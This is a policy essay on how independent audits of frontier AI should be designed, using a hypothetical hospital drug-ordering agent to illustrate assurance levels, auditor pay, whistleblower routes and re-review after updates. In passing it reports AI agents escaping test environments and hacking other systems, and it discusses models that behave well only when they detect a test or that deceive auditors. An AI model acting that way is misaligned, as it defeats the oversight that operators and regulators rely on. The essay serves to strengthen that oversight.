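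The EU's AI Act comes closest to having all three parts. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The standard is a law that no developer can change alone, and the Commission does not need a developer's goodwill to remain the reviewer.

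Nobody yet knows how well this will work. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission, the regulator with the strongest powers, could not use those powers on the incidents that led both companies to invite auditors in.

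The Act would also do little for the soldiers and officers in the surveys, because it excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. METR's review of Anthropic concerned the risk from misaligned models, not whether a targeting officer could rely on one. A drone operator could not learn from any audit published in 2026 how often the drone's software mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

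## How should a frontier AI audit be designed so that operators can rely on it?

An audit helps operators if it shows when they can depend on a system, and if they have good reason to believe the auditor. The best evidence on what makes auditors believable comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which a package of reforms to how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised cut false reports by about 80%. Most other design choices have weaker support, and nobody has tested a complete design on an AI company.

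### Nine design choices

The ratings in the last column are rough judgments.

| Design choice | Main evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| A standard the company cannot change alone | Lending to the English government after 1688 | Moderate: historians dispute the cause, and lenders had more choice than operators |
| Assignment and pay that do not depend on the client | Gujarat experiment | Strong for pollution audits as part of a package, untested for AI |
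| Random repeat checks | Gujarat experiment | Strong as part of the same package, weaker where both auditors might use a bad test |
| Access deep enough to find faults | METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 | Moderate: several cases agree, with no comparison group |
| Managed access for secrets | Chemical weapons inspections | Moderate for narrow questions, weak for judging a whole AI model |
| A confidential route for staff | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Moderate for people's own mistakes, weak for accusations against managers |
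| Written conditions of use | Buchan's argument about weapons reviews | Weak: a good legal argument without data on operators |
| A new review after material changes | METR's finding that Anthropic's low risk depended mainly on limited capabilities | Strong in principle, weak on which changes should count |
| A named body that must act | The worst polluters in Gujarat, which faced closure, cleaned up most | Moderate: one experiment, in which enforcement itself did not vary |

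The standard may be the hardest part of an audit to supply. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws contain few substantive safety rules and generally require only that a company have a policy. Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of safety practices (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But the developer hires the auditor and writes the safety framework that the law requires it to publish.

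Regulators could begin with narrow rules for particular uses, where people agree on what counts as harm. Giving a patient a drug they are allergic to is clearly a failure, and it is easier to test for than a tendency to undermine human control.

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without giving the client control of the money, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers, who have a financial reason to want accurate results. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on which works best. The regulator's fund most resembles the arrangement in Gujarat. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor.

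Some auditors also want rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market would keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors hired under the White House accord. Both writers could profit from such rules, but careless auditors did undercut strict ones in Gujarat.

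If two auditors use the same flawed test, the second audit cannot expose the flaw. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars reduced their emissions only when they detected a test. A second AI auditor should therefore repeat some of the first auditor's tests and also write new ones that the developer has never seen.

### What the assurance levels require

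Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They do not measure safety. An auditor working at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a hospital that saw only "AAL-3" on a certificate would not know whether to buy the product.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
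|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Differences between documents and practice, other systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to key systems, test records, unredacted safety arguments, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
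| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, relevant records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities but mostly takes the company's word for how it works. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, checks whether staff follow the written procedures, and confirms that the model under test is the one customers get. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything and watches major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, which is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, the auditor assumes that the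 company is trying to cheat.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment started soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's autumn work at Anthropic was similar to an AAL-2 audit in length and in its use of staff interviews, but it was narrower because it mainly addressed how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

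The levels are a useful way to tell readers how much an auditor examined. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, so some contributors would benefit if audits became common. But the proposal does not exaggerate what a cheap audit can achieve.

The scheme does not firmly require auditors to be paid from a source other than the audited company until AAL-3, which fits the evidence badly, although Brundage and colleagues want research on alternatives much sooner. In Gujarat, even brief audits became far more truthful after the reforms. Independent pay should therefore be required from AAL-1, where the auditor relies most on the company's statements and has the most room to be lenient.

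The same applies to a confidential way for staff to reach auditors. Brundage and colleagues mention protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers mainly as safeguards for the highest audit levels. But an auditor with three weeks and a few documents needs a tip from an engineer more than an auditor who has spent years inside the company does.

### A hospital agent, from audit to update

Suppose a developer plans to release an AI agent that runs hospital software to assign beds, book scans and draft drug orders. The company, the audit and all figures in this example are invented.

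The health regulator sets the standard, which requires the agent to get a clinician's approval before issuing a drug order and to check every order against the patient's current allergies. The developer can comment on these rules but cannot change them. The regulator picks an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and pays it from a levy on developers.

The auditor works at the developer's office on a company laptop. She can use the agent with and without its safeguards, and read its permissions, the records of a pilot in two hospitals, and the developer's test results. She can also question the engineers. She does not need the full training data or her own copy of the model. If the developer refuses a request, it must give a reason, and she can count an unjustified refusal against it.

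She then runs the agent in a copy of a hospital's computer system with fictional patients. It makes no dangerous mistake in 600 drug orders, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. In a hospital where the agent drafts 400 drug orders a day, a 0.5% failure rate would mean two dangerous drafts a day. She needs 30,000 clean tests to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, so she automates the tests and runs them over a weekend. The agent passes them all, and a second auditor gets the same result on a random fifth of them.

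#### What an engineer with a doubt can do

One of the developer's engineers knows that when a hospital's records server is slow, the agent sometimes uses a saved copy of the allergy list, which may be out of date. The tests missed this because the simulated server was never slow. Her manager says the problem is rare and the launch is on Friday.

She can take it to the developer's internal auditors, if it has any, or write to a confidential office at the regulator. Like NASA's analysts, the office's staff remove her name and can contact her with questions. But only ten people at the company know about the saved lists, so a direct question from the auditor would expose her. The office instead asks the auditor to test for several faults, including slow servers, crashed servers and duplicate patient records. That request doesn't identify the engineer, and once the auditor has reproduced the fault,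 the finding no longer depends on the engineer's account.

In 300 tests with a slow server, the agent uses an old list 12 times, or 4% of the time. If 20 of the hospital's 400 daily orders happen during slowdowns, the agent would use an old list for nearly one order a day. The developer changes the agent so that it stops and alerts a nurse whenever it cannot get a current list. The changed agent passes 3,000 new tests with a slow server.

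This route would not protect everyone. For example, routine tests could not conceal the identity of an engineer who reports what an executive said in a small meeting. Putting the office inside a public authority would help, because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to governments.

Some AI staff appear to welcome outside checks. The Decoder reports that employees of leading AI companies have donated to AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote independent audits. He called the donors "people who know where the bodies are buried". Because donating takes money, it is stronger evidence of support than a survey answer, but a handful of wealthy employees could have made all the donations.

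#### What the hospital receives

The regulator and the developer's board get the full audit report. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. A ward manager also needs instructions, much as Buchan wants weapons reviewers to tell commanders how to use a weapon lawfully. In this case they fit on one page:

- The approval covers version 3.1 on adult wards, with the pharmacy software named in the report.
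- A doctor or authorised nurse must check every drug order before approving it.
- If the agent says it has no current allergy list, staff must check the patient's allergies themselves.
- Nobody has tested the agent on doses for children.
- The approval ends after six months, or earlier if the developer makes a change on the attached list.
- Staff can report faults to the regulator, which can suspend the agent.

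The fourth item may be the most valuable, because a nurse on a children's ward could otherwise assume that "audited" covered her patients. The hospital must also run the agent for two weeks while staff do all the real work themselves, then compare the results. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to companies that develop frontier models, and say that hospitals and other high-risk settings will also need their own assessments. Even an AAL-4 audit of the developer would not show whether the agent can read this hospital's records correctly.

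#### What happens after an update

Three months later, the developer offers version 3.2, which runs on a newer model and can change the settings of infusion pumps, the machines that deliver drugs into a patient's vein. Both changes are on the list, so the approval does not cover version 3.2. The hospital can keep using version 3.1 while the auditor repeats the old tests and designs new ones for the pumps.

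Smaller updates go through automatic tests, and the auditor steps in if the agent fails too many. An urgent security repair can be installed immediately, then is tested that night and reviewed within a week. If the repaired version fails, the regulator has 24 hours to suspend it or publish its reasons for leaving it in use. Without that deadline, an official might receive a worrying report from the auditor and do nothing.

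Brundage and colleagues describe a similar idea, "live certification", in which an approval lapses or drops to a lower level when its assumptions no longer hold. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. A list of named changes is crude, but a hospital can understand it, and the regulator can extend it after each surprise.

### Secrets, speed and scarce auditors

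An auditor with deeper access can leak more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that working in the developer's offices can reduce this risk, because the company does not have to send access credentials over the internet. The company can also lend auditors laptops, log what they open and check what they take away. Similarly, lawyers in American patent cases inspect a rival's source code on secured computers and take no copies with them.

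A developer that logs everything on an auditor's laptop can see whose messages the auditor reads. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell an embedded auditor things they have not told management, but that some may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Any confidential route between staff and the auditor should therefore not pass through the developer's computers.

Protected hardware may eventually reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. Researchers have used it to test models without revealing the model to the tester or the tests to the developer, but Brundage and colleagues report only small trials on models that were not in commercial use.

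Companies may also fear that a court will make them disclose what an auditor writes. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If audits are voluntary, a developer that invites auditors takes on a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. This is a good reason to make audits compulsory for every developer above a certain size.

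Making an audit both fast and thorough is harder. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six. They used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, but they could not question the model involved.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Continuous assessment would let auditors investigate a change without first negotiating a contract and learning the company's systems. It would also require more time from the few people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research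 had 15 to 20.

The shortage of qualified evaluators already weakens some rules. Fortune's *former openai policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access. But a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may not have to use one, according to Brundage and colleagues. The White House accord's December deadline will add to the demand for auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January. The rush could reward firms that produce quick, shallow audits.

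Training academics as part-time auditors, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would help in a year or two. For now, auditors should probably examine fewer systems and test each one thoroughly. In the hospital example, they should run the full 30,000 tests on drug orders but not on scan-room bookings, where a mistake mostly wastes time.

### Auditors who grow too close and operators who stop checking

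Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping embedded auditors independent by rotating them regularly and requiring a waiting period before they can join the company. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The auditors' colleagues who do not work at the developer could also review the findings.

When auditors rotate, the new ones have to learn the systems from scratch, but replacing only a third of the team each year would keep some of the knowledge. There is no evidence yet on how quickly embedded AI auditors lose their independence, since the first such assessment took place only in March 2026. Researchers could test this by giving the same records to embedded auditors and outsiders, and checking whether the embedded auditors become more lenient over time.

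Operators can also undo the benefit of a good audit by checking less themselves, like the analysts in the earlier example. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing that a review took place could create a false sense of security. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in financial auditing, an "expectations gap" in which the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less.

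A hospital can measure this problem directly. Suppose that each month it adds 50 wrong drug orders for fictional patients to the nurses' queue, and software blocks them from reaching the pharmacy. If nurses caught 45 before the certificate arrived and catch only 30 afterwards, the share they miss has risen from 10% to 40%. The hospital could then slow the queue or add staff, and the regulator could make a minimum catch rate a condition of the approval.

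Planting errors takes up nurses' time and may annoy them, but it gives better evidence than a survey about trust, because a nurse may mistakenly believe that she checks every order.

### Could internal auditors do the job?

Internal auditors are employees who check how well a company manages its risks. They work separately from the teams that build or test the product, and they report to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers need internal auditors because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and companies do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that these auditors could look beyond individual models.

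The argument for using internal auditors instead of outsiders is that they can see more at less risk. Confidential information stays inside the company, nobody has to negotiate access, and an internal auditor who already knows the hospital agent could have heard about the slow server months before the launch. Training internal auditors would also ease the shortage of outside ones.

But Schuett concedes that senior management can capture an internal audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. At Boeing, for example, some reviewers reported undue pressure and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns, according to Brundage and colleagues. A hospital also cannot tell whether an internal auditor was too frightened to report a problem, since the certificate would be the same either way.

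Internal audit is useful alongside external audit but is a poor replacement for it. The internal team could review minor updates alone, with an outside auditor rechecking a random sample. The outside auditor should also read every objection the internal team has raised.

### Private auditors or government inspectors?

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* examined nine American auditing systems for high-risk activities. Public bodies tended to be more involved where failures could badly harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where audits were expensive or involved sensitive information, and where a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI seems to meet all of these conditions. The cases show that governments often conduct audits themselves when the stakes are high, but nine cases cannot establish that public auditors do better work.

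Government inspectors do not need to win clients, and a law can let them enter a company without its consent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Government inspectors can also see classified information, which matters if the company's customer is an army.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditing avoids giving one institution too much power. Their own figures weaken the first argument, because the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which made it larger than METR or Apollo Research. A government that pays well enough can apparently hire the experts it needs, though the institute's American counterpart had far less money.

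Their second argument is stronger, especially for military AI. A defence ministry that inspected its own targeting software would be both the customer and the auditor, as it is in an Article 36 review. The American government also showed in its dispute with Anthropic that it may punish a supplier for restricting its products. Inspectors who answered to the same officials might be quicker to find faults in a company that had fallen out of favour.

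For the hospital agent, it seems best to have private auditors do most of the testing, and a public body assign and pay them, repeat some of their tests and decide whether to suspend the product. Brundage and colleagues suggest a supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was set up after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body could withdraw an auditor's licence for careless work.

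The public body that audits a targeting program would have to be outside the defence ministry and have staff with security clearances. A legislature's own audit office might be suitable, because the commanders who want the weapon do not control the office's budget or promotions. It could keep the test results secret and still give the operator a page of conditions, including how often the program mistook civilians for fighters and in what settings.
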